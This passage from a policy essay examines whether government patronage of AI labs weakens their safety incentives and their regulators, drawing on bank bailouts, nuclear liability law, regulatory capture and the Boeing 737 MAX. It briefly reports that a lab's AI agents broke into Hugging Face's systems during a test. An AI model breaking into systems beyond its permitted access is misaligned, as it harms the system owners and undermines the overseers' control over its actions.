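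South Korea also eliminated the team leader with the clearest public commitment on severe AI risks. Naver was the only one of the original five to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The next month it published a framework in which it promised to assess its most capable models every three months for misuse and loss of control. The ministry dropped Naver over the Chinese component in its model, so the decision doesn't show what officials thought of the framework, though it suggests that having one did not protect Naver.

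The American champions look better on safety because OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon have all published frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. But they did so before the export program existed, and nearly every large American lab has such a framework, so officials didn't need to consider safety to choose labs that had one. Many of the other companies in the program don't train frontier models.

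Officials could reasonably leave safety to the law and choose champions on other grounds. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to manage the risks of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. But the contest's teams are probably exempt from this requirement, because a thousand of the chips the ministry has been supplying would perform far fewer calculations than that in six months. The new program is to buy 10,000 newer chips, which could be enough to train a model above the threshold.

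Until then, a Korean team that delays its model for more safety testing risks losing points for capability and gets none for the testing. The August scores were so close that even a five-point safety item could have changed which team was eliminated.

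## Do firms that expect state protection take more risks?

South Korea's ministry has shown three times that it will stop paying for a team's chips. Many governments find it much harder to withdraw support, and a firm that expects its government to keep supporting it has less reason to be careful. Economists began studying such firms in the 1970s, starting with Hungarian factories and later focusing mostly on banks.

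### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that his country's state-owned companies could keep spending more than they earned. When one made a loss, officials gave it a subsidy, a tax break, an easy loan or permission to raise its prices. Managers therefore had more reason to win favor with ministries than to control costs. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. It depends on what managers expect, so it can affect a company that has never needed a rescue.

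Even a sensible government can encourage money-losing projects by rescuing them, as the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in 1995. Suppose a lender puts $1 billion into a project that has nothing to show after a year, but another $1 billion would finish it and bring in $1.5 billion. The lender can't recover the first billion, so it is $500 million better off if it pays again, even though it loses $500 million overall. If borrowers know the lender will always pay again, they will propose projects like this one.

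The lender would do better if it could commit in advance not to pay twice. Dewatripont and Maskin thought that borrowing from many small lenders could create this commitment, because none of them can afford the second payment alone. But small lenders also turn away good projects that take a long time. A national treasury can nearly always afford the second payment, so companies have reason to doubt its promises to let them fail.

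Kornai's firms needed help because they lost money. An AI lab might also need help because it had hurt people, and the state could then pay the victims or block their lawsuits. A government could rescue labs from bankruptcy without limiting their liability for accidents, or the reverse. Protection after an accident affects safety more directly, because it lowers the cost to labs of the harm that safety work prevents.

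### A lab with a patron

The numbers in this example are invented. A lab spends s billion dollars on safety before it releases a model. The chance of a disaster is p(s) = 0.1e^(−s), which is 10 percent if the lab spends nothing and falls by about 63 percent with each billion it adds. A disaster would cost the lab L, of which the state would cover a share g. The lab also has franchise value V, here the future profit it expects from government business, and q is the chance that the state would drop it after a disaster. The lab chooses s to minimize

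s + p(s) × [(1 − g)L + qV]

The part in square brackets is what a disaster would cost the lab after any help from the state. Call it K. With this formula for risk, a little more safety spending reduces the expected loss by p(s) × K for each dollar spent. The lab keeps spending until that falls to one dollar, so it ends up with a risk of 1/K, where K is in billions. If L is $100 billion, the results are:

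| What the state does | g | qV | K | Safety spending | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | $100 billion | $2.30 billion | 1% |
| Covers half the loss | 0.5 | 0 | $50 billion | $1.61 billion | 2% |
| Covers half, but may drop the lab | 0.5 | $50 billion | $100 billion | $2.30 billion | 1% |
| Covers nothing and may drop the lab | 0 | $50 billion | $150 billion | $2.71 billion | 0.67% |

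If the government covers half of this lab's losses from an accident, the lab takes twice the risk, but the threat of losing $50 billion of government business brings that risk back down. Patronage makes the lab safer only if the government business it would expect to lose after an accident (qV) is worth more than the losses the government would cover (gL).

A government can't easily increase V without also changing q and g. Suppose the lab's government business is worth $100 billion and the state would drop the lab half the time, which gives the qV of $50 billion in the table. If the army comes to depend on the lab's models, q might fall to 0.1, which reduces qV to $10 billion. With half its losses covered, the lab then accepts a risk of 1.67 percent. The state also has more reason to cover the losses of a lab it can't do without, so g may rise as q falls.

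The formula leaves out harm to outsiders. If the disaster would also cost other people $900 billion, society would want the lab to act as if K were $1,000 billion. The lab would then spend $4.61 billion and reduce the risk to 0.1 percent. The risk in every row of the table is at least six times that high, including the row without a patron. Courts could make the lab pay for some of this harm, but they can't collect more than the lab and its insurers have.

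### What banks did

Banks are the best place to test these ideas, because governments have rescued many of them and banks keep detailed records of their risks. A simple comparison of rescued banks with others would be misleading, since reckless banks need rescuing more often.

*Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2012) uses regional politics in Germany to estimate how expecting a bailout affects a bank's risk-taking. Political conditions in a bank's region affected whether it could expect a bailout but had no direct effect on how risky it was. The data cover every capital rescue and distressed exit in German banking from 1995 to 2006. When a bank's expectation of a bailout rose by two standard deviations, a large change, its chance of official distress rose from 6.6 to 9.4 percent.

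In the working-paper version, Dam and Koetter also examined whether supervisors could counteract this. They found that warnings didn't help, but action against a bank's managers did, and penalties helped somewhat less. That makes sense if the people who choose the risks care more about their own jobs than about the bank's reputation with its supervisor.

Germany's public savings banks lent more cautiously after they lost government protection. The state guaranteed them until 2001, when a legal challenge forced it to stop. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2010) followed the banks and their borrowers from 1996 to 2006 and found that the banks stopped lending to their riskiest customers. The average borrower's Z-score, a measure of how far a company is from bankruptcy, improved by 7.5 percent, and the average loan shrank by 17.2 percent. The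 remaining borrowers paid 0.46 percentage points more in interest, or €4,600 a year on a loan of €1 million, even though they were safer customers. German banks that had never had the guarantee didn't change in these ways.

However, *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* found that the same reform made savings banks take more risks. The larger public banks, the Landesbanken, had also lost their guarantees, and they passed some of their higher borrowing costs on to the savings banks. That made a savings bank's future less profitable, so it had less to lose by failing. In the worked example's terms, the reform lowered both g and V, and the two studies differ on which change had the larger effect.

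The Landesbanken had a four-year transition in which they could still issue guaranteed bonds. A study that Hainz presented compared their lending with that of unprotected private banks. After 2001 the Landesbanken lent to riskier borrowers, especially the ones that stood to lose the most franchise value. Several later needed rescuing when their investments in American mortgage securities collapsed. A government that plans to withdraw protection from a lab should probably not announce it four years ahead and let the lab keep raising cheap money in the meantime.

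The European Union's later attempt to end bank bailouts was more successful. Its rules force investors to bear a failing bank's losses before taxpayers do. *Effects of the EU Resolution Framework on Moral Hazard and Market Discipline* found that under these rules, banks that had previously been likely to get a bailout reduced their risks more than others. Banks with high franchise value seem to have been especially careful.

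Michael Keeley, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, provided the best-known evidence on franchise value. The United States had insured bank deposits since the 1930s, which gave banks a reason to take more risks, but serious trouble started only in the early 1980s. Keeley (1988), in *Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking*, suggested that banks had been cautious because they had little competition and didn't want to lose valuable charters. In his explanation, increased competition made the charters less valuable, so banks held less capital and bought riskier assets. Data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986 fit this explanation, although later studies of franchise value had mixed results.

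In banking, more competition may reduce caution, as it often does in the race models. But a government that shelters a few labs from competition to make them careful also makes them harder to drop. This weakens the threat of being dropped, which is supposed to keep them careful.

### Looking safer on paper

In 2008 and 2009 the US Treasury invested about $205 billion in 707 banks to get them through the financial crisis. *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2014) used data on which banks had applied to compare those the government approved with those it turned down. The study adjusted for loan demand in each bank's market, since a bank in a depressed town might lend differently whether or not it received aid.

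The rescued banks looked safer to regulators because they had more capital relative to their assets. But they made riskier loans and bought riskier securities, mostly within broad categories that the rules treated as equally risky, so the official ratios didn't reflect the added risk. Investors did notice it, and the banks' beta, which measures how strongly a company's share price moves with the stock market, rose from 0.80 to 1.01 in a year, according to the slides for *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*. The increase in risk was larger at banks with weaker boards.

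Likewise, a lab whose patron checks a few published test scores could improve those scores and cut the work that nobody measures, such as looking for dangers the tests don't cover. The lab would then appear more careful after it got government support. Bank regulators missed most of the change even though they had decades of practice and legal access to the banks' books.

An important difference between banks and labs is what they gain from taking risks. A bank gambles for the chance of a bigger profit. A lab that skips a safety test saves some money and releases its model sooner, which may or may not be worth much.

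### Nuclear plants that lost their safety net

Nuclear power is closer to AI in this respect, because an owner that neglects safety saves money on maintenance but risks an accident. For decades, regulated utilities owned every commercial reactor in the United States, and regulators let them charge customers enough to cover their costs. Starting in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half to independent companies, which had to cover their costs with whatever buyers would pay for their electricity. Some officials feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

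In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared reactors that utilities sold, before and after the sale, with reactors they kept. The sold reactors became safer and generated more electricity. Most safety problems at a reactor lead to a shutdown, and an independent owner earns nothing while the plant is off. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in $960,000 a day. A regulated utility had less reason to worry about losing that revenue.

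The improvement may have been small. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* reexamined the data on unplanned emergency shutdowns after correcting several problems in the earlier research, and found a much smaller effect that was not significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. But neither study found that the sales made the plants less safe, so neither supports the fear that companies would neglect safety without guaranteed income.

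This offers little reassurance about AI labs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors at every nuclear plant and can order a plant to close. Good maintenance also prevents both costly shutdowns and meltdowns. At a lab, the work that keeps a model available to paying customers overlaps much less with the work that stops a terrorist from misusing it, and a dangerous model can keep earning money until there is an incident.

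### Laws that limit what an accident costs

The American nuclear industry kept one kind of state protection, a legal limit on what it has to pay for an accident. In the 1950s the government wanted private companies to build reactors, but insurers wouldn't cover the worst accidents and manufacturers refused to risk bankruptcy, so Congress set the limit in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

Today each nuclear plant site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all American reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law releases the companies from liability above that total, and Congress decides what to do. In return, victims of a major release of radiation don't have to prove that anyone was negligent.

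A liability limit's effect on safety depends on whether it replaces no liability or full liability. In the worked example, suppose a law makes the lab pay outsiders without proof of negligence, but only up to $100 billion of their $900 billion loss. With no patron, K rises from $100 billion to $200 billion, and the risk falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Full liability would reduce the risk to 0.1 percent if the lab could pay, but few companies could pay $900 billion, so it may not be a realistic alternative.

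Shared payments also give reactor owners a reason to watch each other. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up an institute that inspects and grades their plants. A similar pool for AI would make a careful lab pay for a careless rival's disaster, so the careful lab would have a reason to complain about the rival's safeguards beforehand. Insurance premiums have done less to encourage safety. Under an older version of the scheme, a good safety record could cut a reactor's premium by a fifth, or about $160,000 a year, which the reactor earned in four hours from selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour.

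Removing the legal limit on liability wouldn't necessarily make companies expect to pay. Japanese law sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the plant's owner, Tepco, couldn't pay all the compensation, so the government lent it the money through a special fund and bought control of the company. Tepco's shareholders lost most of their investment, but they would also have lost that in a bankruptcy.

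Military suppliers have a different legal protection, the government contractor defense. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off the Virginia coast and its copilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military supplier isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about any dangers that only the supplier knew of.

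A court might not let an AI lab use the government contractor defense. The Pentagon doesn't give a lab precise specifications for how a general model should behave, so the lab makes most of the design decisions itself. A lab would have a better chance with a custom model for a classified network. Boyle's third condition helps safety by rewarding suppliers for being honest with the buyer, but it covers only dangers the supplier knew about, so a lab that tests less has less to disclose.

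The government can also promise to pay a contractor's losses. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, allows it to indemnify defense contractors for "unusually hazardous" risks, and it has done so for work with nuclear materials and rocket fuel. The promise covers ordinary carelessness but not bad faith by the company's senior managers. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, companies that sell antiterrorism technology can have their liability limited to a set amount of insurance, but only after they show the Department of Homeland Security that the technology works.

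### Could the nuclear model work for AI?

Cristian Trout proposes a version for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Developers of frontier models would be liable, without proof of negligence, for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have caused one. Only the developer would have to pay, so victims wouldn't have to work out which of several companies to sue, and the amount would be capped. Every developer would have to buy insurance. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor the labs and lobby for stricter regulation, as they did with nuclear power.

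Some AI disasters could be too large for any insurer. In a companion paper, Trout suggests that the government insure against these and charge each lab a fee based on its risk. This would remove the moral hazard in the worked example. If the state covers half the loss but charges the lab p(s) × gL, the lab pays for its own risk again and reduces it to 1 percent. If the fee also accounts for the $900 billion of harm to outsiders, the lab reduces the risk to 0.1 percent.

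Nobody knows p(s), so Trout would survey experts, including those at the labs, and use a scoring method that pays people more for honest answers. The fees would help fund safety research. But a government promoting the same labs abroad might keep the fees low, as has happened with flood insurance. The US flood program charged many homeowners less than their risk justified, and in 2017 Congress canceled $16 billion of the program's debt.

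*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much coverage incidents of different severity should get. A radiation leak happens at a particular time and place, but a model might give thousands of people slightly better advice on making malware, and a court would struggle to connect any one attack to the model. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers civilian nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear.

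Nuclear liability was originally limited because companies wouldn't build reactors without that protection. This reason doesn't apply to AI either, since labs have already committed enormous sums without a limit on their liability. Giving them one now would subsidize investment they are already making, though the government could still ask for something valuable in return, such as mandatory insurance or liability without proof of negligence.

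### Would Washington rescue a failing lab?

In early November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen" for data centers. Wingrove reported in *Trump administration rules out AI backstop amid OpenAI uproar* that the company had committed to spend $1.4 trillion on data centers and chips. It had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of the year, more than three times its revenue.

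Friar withdrew the remark the same day, saying that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, writing that the country had at least five major frontier labs and that "if one fails, others will take its place."

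OpenAI was asking for other help at the time. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the White House on November 18 that OpenAI wanted loan guarantees or grants that could support its data centers (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). But according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* (2025), the same proposal asked for a manufacturing tax credit to cover AI data centers, and for loans and guarantees to go to companies that make transformers and other equipment for the power grid. Those loans and guarantees would help OpenAI get electricity sooner but wouldn't pay its debts.

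Warren suspected a deliberate strategy to tie OpenAI so closely to the economy that the government would have to step in. *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) had argued earlier that month that technology companies aren't like banks, and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. When a bank collapses, depositors may panic and withdraw money from other banks, but a collapsed lab's customers can move to another lab within weeks.

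Sacks's promise is therefore believable if a single lab fails because of its own mistakes, but less so if the whole industry is in trouble, because the other labs couldn't take over. In 2008, governments found it much harder to let many banks fail together than to let one fail alone. A lab that expects governments to treat AI labs the same way has a reason to take the same gamble as its rivals, such as a huge commitment to data centers, since it is more likely to get help if they all fail at once.

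The federal government has since lent heavily to utilities that power data centers. In February 2026 it closed a $26.5 billion loan package for two utilities in Georgia and Alabama. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Largest Loan in Department History* (2026) describes the package as a way to lower customers' bills. Latitude Media reported that it would also help the utilities prepare for data centers. In July a Texas utility got a loan of up to $3.26 billion for power lines. The office that makes these loans has more than $289 billion available, according to Power Magazine.

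Federal loans to utilities that build power plants for data centers don't go to AI labs. But the utilities need the data centers to keep running, and the government wants its loans repaid. If a lab's collapse left a new gas plant without customers, the federal lender would have a reason to support a rescue. Government ownership of shares in a lab would have a similar effect. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that President Trump spoke in June of making the labs' success a "partnership" with the public.

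Critics already call some of this a bailout. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, use law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules. Their examples of covert bailouts include a bill to speed up data center construction, which the Senate passed in November, and an exemption from federal rules that makes it easier to sell some data center debt to investors. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asked Democrats to reject any publicly funded rescue of the industry before anyone requests one.

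"Bailout" seems too strong a word for most of these measures. A faster building permit makes a lab's plans cheaper but doesn't cover the lab's losses if the plans fail. The exemption for data center debt makes it easier for lenders to pass risk on to other investors, without guaranteeing that anyone will be repaid. Spreading the risk could still raise the chance of a bailout later, because a government is more likely to intervene if pension funds would lose money too.

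A rescue from bankruptcy could make a lab safer, because a lab that is running out of cash has a strong reason to release a model before it is ready. Struggling airlines similarly tended to have more accidents. But labs that expect help can also take on larger commitments, which they need fast growth to meet. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. A company with commitments that large can withstand a six-week delay but might not survive a two-year one.

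### What happens to a lab after an accident?

No American official has promised to pay for a disaster that an AI lab causes, but the government has moved toward leniency for companies that report cyber incidents. In November 2026 the White House's AI task force urged agencies to give these companies at least 12 months of flexibility if they report in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026). A month earlier, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ, the task force had warned AI developers of unspecified consequences if they failed to report and deal with incidents.

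Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer think the proposal protects labs from paying for high-profile hacks. That goes further than the task force's reported recommendation, which concerns penalties from regulators and leaves victims free to sue. The recommendation also seems to cover both companies that suffer attacks and companies whose models carry them out.

There is a good argument for this kind of leniency. American pilots who report an unintentional mistake within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, and airlines and regulators have learned a lot about near misses from the reports. The program doesn't cover accidents or deliberate violations. These exceptions are as important as the leniency, because a lab that could escape punishment for any incident by reporting it would have more reason to report incidents but less reason to prevent them.

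The US government has so far given labs little reason to think they would lose its support after an accident. OpenAI was on the reported list of planned national champions four months after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Anthropic, by contrast, lost its Pentagon business in a dispute that involved no accident.

A patron's threat to drop a lab after a disaster is also weaker if the patron might drop the lab for other reasons. Suppose a lab has a 30 percent chance of losing its government business even if nothing goes wrong, and a 50 percent chance after a disaster. Avoiding the disaster then lowers the chance of losing the business by only 20 percentage points. If the business is worth $100 billion, a disaster reduces its expected value by $20 billion, instead of the $50 billion it would if the business were otherwise secure. With half its losses covered, the lab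 in the worked example would then accept a risk of 1.4 percent, which is more than it would accept with no patron.

The Hugging Face break-in was a small incident, and the government might react very differently to one that killed people. NASA kept buying boosters from Thiokol after seven astronauts died, but it had no other supplier. The Pentagon has several AI labs to choose from, so it could drop one and still have others to buy from.

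## Does state patronage weaken the regulators of the firms it supports?

A government that keeps buying from a lab after an accident can still fine the lab, tighten the rules or take a model off the market. The officials who make those decisions often don't buy anything from the lab, but they may still go easy on it because it has won them over or because a more powerful part of the government wants it to succeed.

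### How firms win over their regulators

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation and get it in a form that benefits them. Rules can keep out new competitors, prop up prices or hold back a substitute product, and politicians supply them in return for votes and money. A few firms with a lot at stake will organize to get such rules, while each of their many customers loses too little to organize against them. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new company start a major network since it began regulating American airlines in 1938.

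Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, focused on what a regulator knows and the rest of the government doesn't. Suppose a government pays a lab to repair a security weakness. The repair costs either $20 million or $100 million, and only the lab knows which. The government has to offer $100 million to be sure of getting the work done, so a lab that can do it for $20 million keeps $80 million. A regulator who examines the lab may discover the true cost. The lab would spend up to $80 million to stop the regulator from reporting it, perhaps by giving officials well-paid jobs later. If those favors are worth only half as much to the officials as they cost the lab, the government has to reward the officials with at least $40 million for telling the truth.

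The government could instead reimburse whatever the repair costs. The lab would then gain nothing by hiding the cost, but it would also have no reason to look for a cheaper repair.

In Laffont and Tirole's model, regulators can hide evidence but can't invent it. They conclude that a group has more power over regulation if it benefits from the government's ignorance. A lab that has found a danger in its own AI system benefits from that ignorance, while the people the system might hurt do not.

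Regulators can also favor a firm without getting anything in return. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they understand little about AI turn to experts, and that many AI experts work for the largest companies. An official who has learned about AI from a lab's engineers will tend to worry about the same risks they do.

State patronage makes these problems worse because it gives the firm more to lose from a bad finding, and so more reason to prevent one. It also gives officials who are promoting a lab abroad a reason to avoid hearing bad news about it.

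### What would count as evidence of capture?

A regulator may agree with a firm because it thinks the firm is right. An agency that approved 95 percent of the models labs submitted might be captured, but it might also be strict, if labs know its standards and submit only models that will pass.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, complain that generations of researchers have mostly shown a correlation between what agencies decided and what industries wanted. They define capture as repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). Engstrom (2013) adds that anyone who claims capture must compare the outcome with some idea of the public interest, and people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket using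 the aims Congress wrote into the law, and he treats capture as a matter of degree.

A convincing case would therefore show that:

- the decision served the public worse than the law intended
- the firm wanted that decision
- the firm did something that could have brought it about, such as offering officials jobs
- the regulator would probably have decided differently otherwise

Evidence of lobbying usually shows what a firm wanted and how it tried to get it, but it doesn't show whether the decision was bad or would have happened anyway.

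This definition doesn't cover one danger of patronage. If a minister tells a regulator to leave a national champion alone, and the champion never asked for that, the regulator is just as weak as if the industry had captured it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Besides its military work, Boeing makes airliners that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify as safe. In March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, the latest update of a design from the 1960s. On October 29, 2018, a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157.

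Both aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time, although each aircraft had two. On the Lion Air flight, a faulty sensor led MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. Boeing had used a safer version of MCAS, which compared two sensors, on the Air Force's refueling tanker, but didn't carry that design over to the airliner.

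The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing paid and managed about 1,500 people in this program, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw it. Boeing and other manufacturers had lobbied for more delegation, and President Trump signed a law expanding it about three weeks before the Lion Air crash.

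The fullest official account of what went wrong is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after investigating for 18 months and obtaining about 600,000 pages of records. They blamed bad assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. They attributed the poor oversight to regulatory capture. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists among the main factors production pressure and "conflicted representation", in which the employees who acted for the FAA also owed loyalty to Boeing.

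Some of the committee's evidence was quite specific:

- A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this and didn't tell the agency.
- In a 2016 survey at Boeing, 39 percent of the employees doing FAA work who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.
- FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers over how to protect the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris.
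- After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

Boeing also had a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator.

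Poor maintenance and pilot error could explain part of the disaster, but they don't explain why the FAA certified an aircraft that one bad sensor could bring down. The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic installed a refurbished sensor that gave wrong readings. Investigators found that the photos he offered as proof of his work showed a different aircraft. On the next flight, a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the part that MCAS was moving. The captain didn't record this for the crew that flew the following day. Some critics blamed the pilots who crashed, though both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s.

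Deception is a more serious alternative to capture as an explanation for the FAA's failure. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA officials who decided what training the MAX required. If the FAA didn't know how powerful MCAS was, it may have failed because Boeing misled it rather than because it wanted to please Boeing. However, the FAA was easy to mislead because it had agreed to get most of its information from Boeing. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification followed the rules, in which case Congress shares the blame for those rules.

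Pentagon orders probably had little effect on how the FAA certified the MAX, but they could have mattered more for the penalties. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company met certain terms. Boeing had to pay $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines and victims' families. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, less than the company's average daily revenue in 2018.

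In January 2024, two days before that agreement expired, a panel blew off a MAX in flight. The Justice Department decided Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal that December. In March 2025 the Air Force chose Boeing to build its next fighter jet. Two months later the Justice Department gave up the guilty plea in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. The judge dismissed the case in November 2025 despite his doubts that this served the public.

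A conviction could have put Boeing's federal contracts at risk, although the Pentagon can make exceptions. But prosecutors also make deals that avoid a conviction with companies that sell nothing to the military, and they said they might lose at trial against Boeing. The 20-month grounding of the MAX cost Boeing more than $20 billion, far more than the penalties did.

The FAA became stricter with Boeing even though the Pentagon still needed the company, but only after hundreds of people had died in MAX crashes. In 2019 the agency took over the final inspection of every new MAX, and in 2024 it limited how many MAX jets Boeing could build each month. It began returning some inspections to Boeing only in September 2025. A regulator with its own legal powers was therefore able to act against an important military supplier.

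### Officials who go to work for suppliers

GAO found that 14 large defense contractors in 2019 employed 37,032 people who had left the Pentagon since 2014, including 1,718 former senior or acquisition officials. The contractors employed 1.7 percent of the senior and acquisition officials who had left, compared with 2.5 percent of other former staff. Most people who buy weapons for the government therefore don't go on to work for a large contractor, but one well-placed official can be enough to influence a contract.

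GAO's earlier count, based on 2006 data, came closer to measuring conflicts of interest. GAO found 2,435 former officials at 52 contractors. At least 422 could have worked on contracts related to their old agencies, and at least nine on the same contracts they had overseen, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. GAO didn't claim any of them had broken the rules.

Investors seem to think these connections are valuable. Luechinger and Moser (2014), in *The value of the revolving door*, looked at every Senate-confirmed Defense Department appointee of six administrations. They measured whether the share price of an appointee's former company rose more than the market's movement implied when the government announced the appointment. This extra rise is called an "abnormal" return.

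Luechinger and Moser found positive abnormal stock returns. In their earlier working paper, the effect was larger for top positions and for appointments that investors hadn't anticipated. It didn't appear in placebo tests. They note that earlier research on political connections in the United States had conflicting results.

A rise in the share price shows that investors expected the company to profit, perhaps because the appointee would favor it or would understand its products. The evidence also concerns an agency that buys things, whereas a safety regulator has less money to hand out, though its decisions can matter more to a lab than a contract does. Regulators also need people who know how labs work, and a rule against hiring anyone from a lab would exclude many of them.

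### Have AI labs captured their regulators?

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked experts from government, research and advocacy groups how companies influence American AI policy. In 15 of the 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, experts named agenda-setting, which means influencing the problems and solutions that officials consider. Experts named direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews and influence over academics in ten.

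Most interviewees didn't think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that companies would get weak rules or none. One described companies telling policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an AI arms race to China. Governments use much the same argument to justify backing national champions, so a company can use it to ask for both lighter rules and state support.

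Wei and colleagues didn't choose their interviewees at random, and they excluded anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. Nobody was enforcing rules on these models in the United States at the time, so the interviews can't show how companies treat an active regulator. The researchers also left out cases where industry influence benefited the public.

David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI in 2025, has accused Anthropic of the kind of capture that Stigler described. Fortune reported his claim that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow. Such lobbying would be unusual for a technology company, because they have rarely sought rules that keep out competitors, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Wei and colleagues caution that companies also accuse others of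 capture when it serves their own interests.

Public records of lobbying provide little support for either fear. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analyzed 2,664 comments that companies, universities and others sent to American agencies about 40 proposed AI policies, to see whether companies were overwhelming officials with technical information. Businesses cited less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length. But public comments don't show what companies say in private meetings, and a company might save its best arguments for those.

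Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found much more cause for concern in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, identifying 249 cases that fit patterns of capture in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three AI summits. One of the most common patterns was the argument that regulation stifles innovation. Companies make that argument to get weaker rules, but some people believe it for independent reasons, and it is sometimes true. The count also doesn't show how often the reported behavior changed a policy.

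### Mistral and the EU's AI Act

In 2023 European negotiators were deciding whether the AI Act should regulate the general models that other AI products rely on. Mistral, then a few months old, wanted to avoid such rules. One of its cofounders, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently cited him as an example of the revolving door, because he had criticized technology companies in office and then lobbied for a provision that would exempt Mistral.

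That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The French government argued that strict rules would prevent Europe from building rivals to American companies. The final deal in December was stricter. It requires all developers of general models to document them, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks. President Macron criticized the deal, but France voted for the law in February 2024.

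Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament were furious because they had heard for months that lighter rules would help a European company stay independent of Big Tech. In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive joined other business leaders in asking for a two-year delay to major parts of the law. The company also signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with the rules on general-purpose models, including its safety chapter.

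France's position meets some of the tests for regulatory capture. Mistral wanted weak rules, and it had a former minister to argue for them. But Germany and Italy took the same position, and Italy had no comparable lab to protect. France might well have opposed the rules even without Mistral's lobbying, because it wanted a national champion and thought regulation would hinder one.

France also couldn't decide the matter alone. The European Commission enforces the rules for general models, and it answers to 27 countries, most of which have no leading lab. In the United States, a lab's main promoter and its likely regulator are both part of the federal government, and may even be in the same department.

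### Anthropic's draft bill

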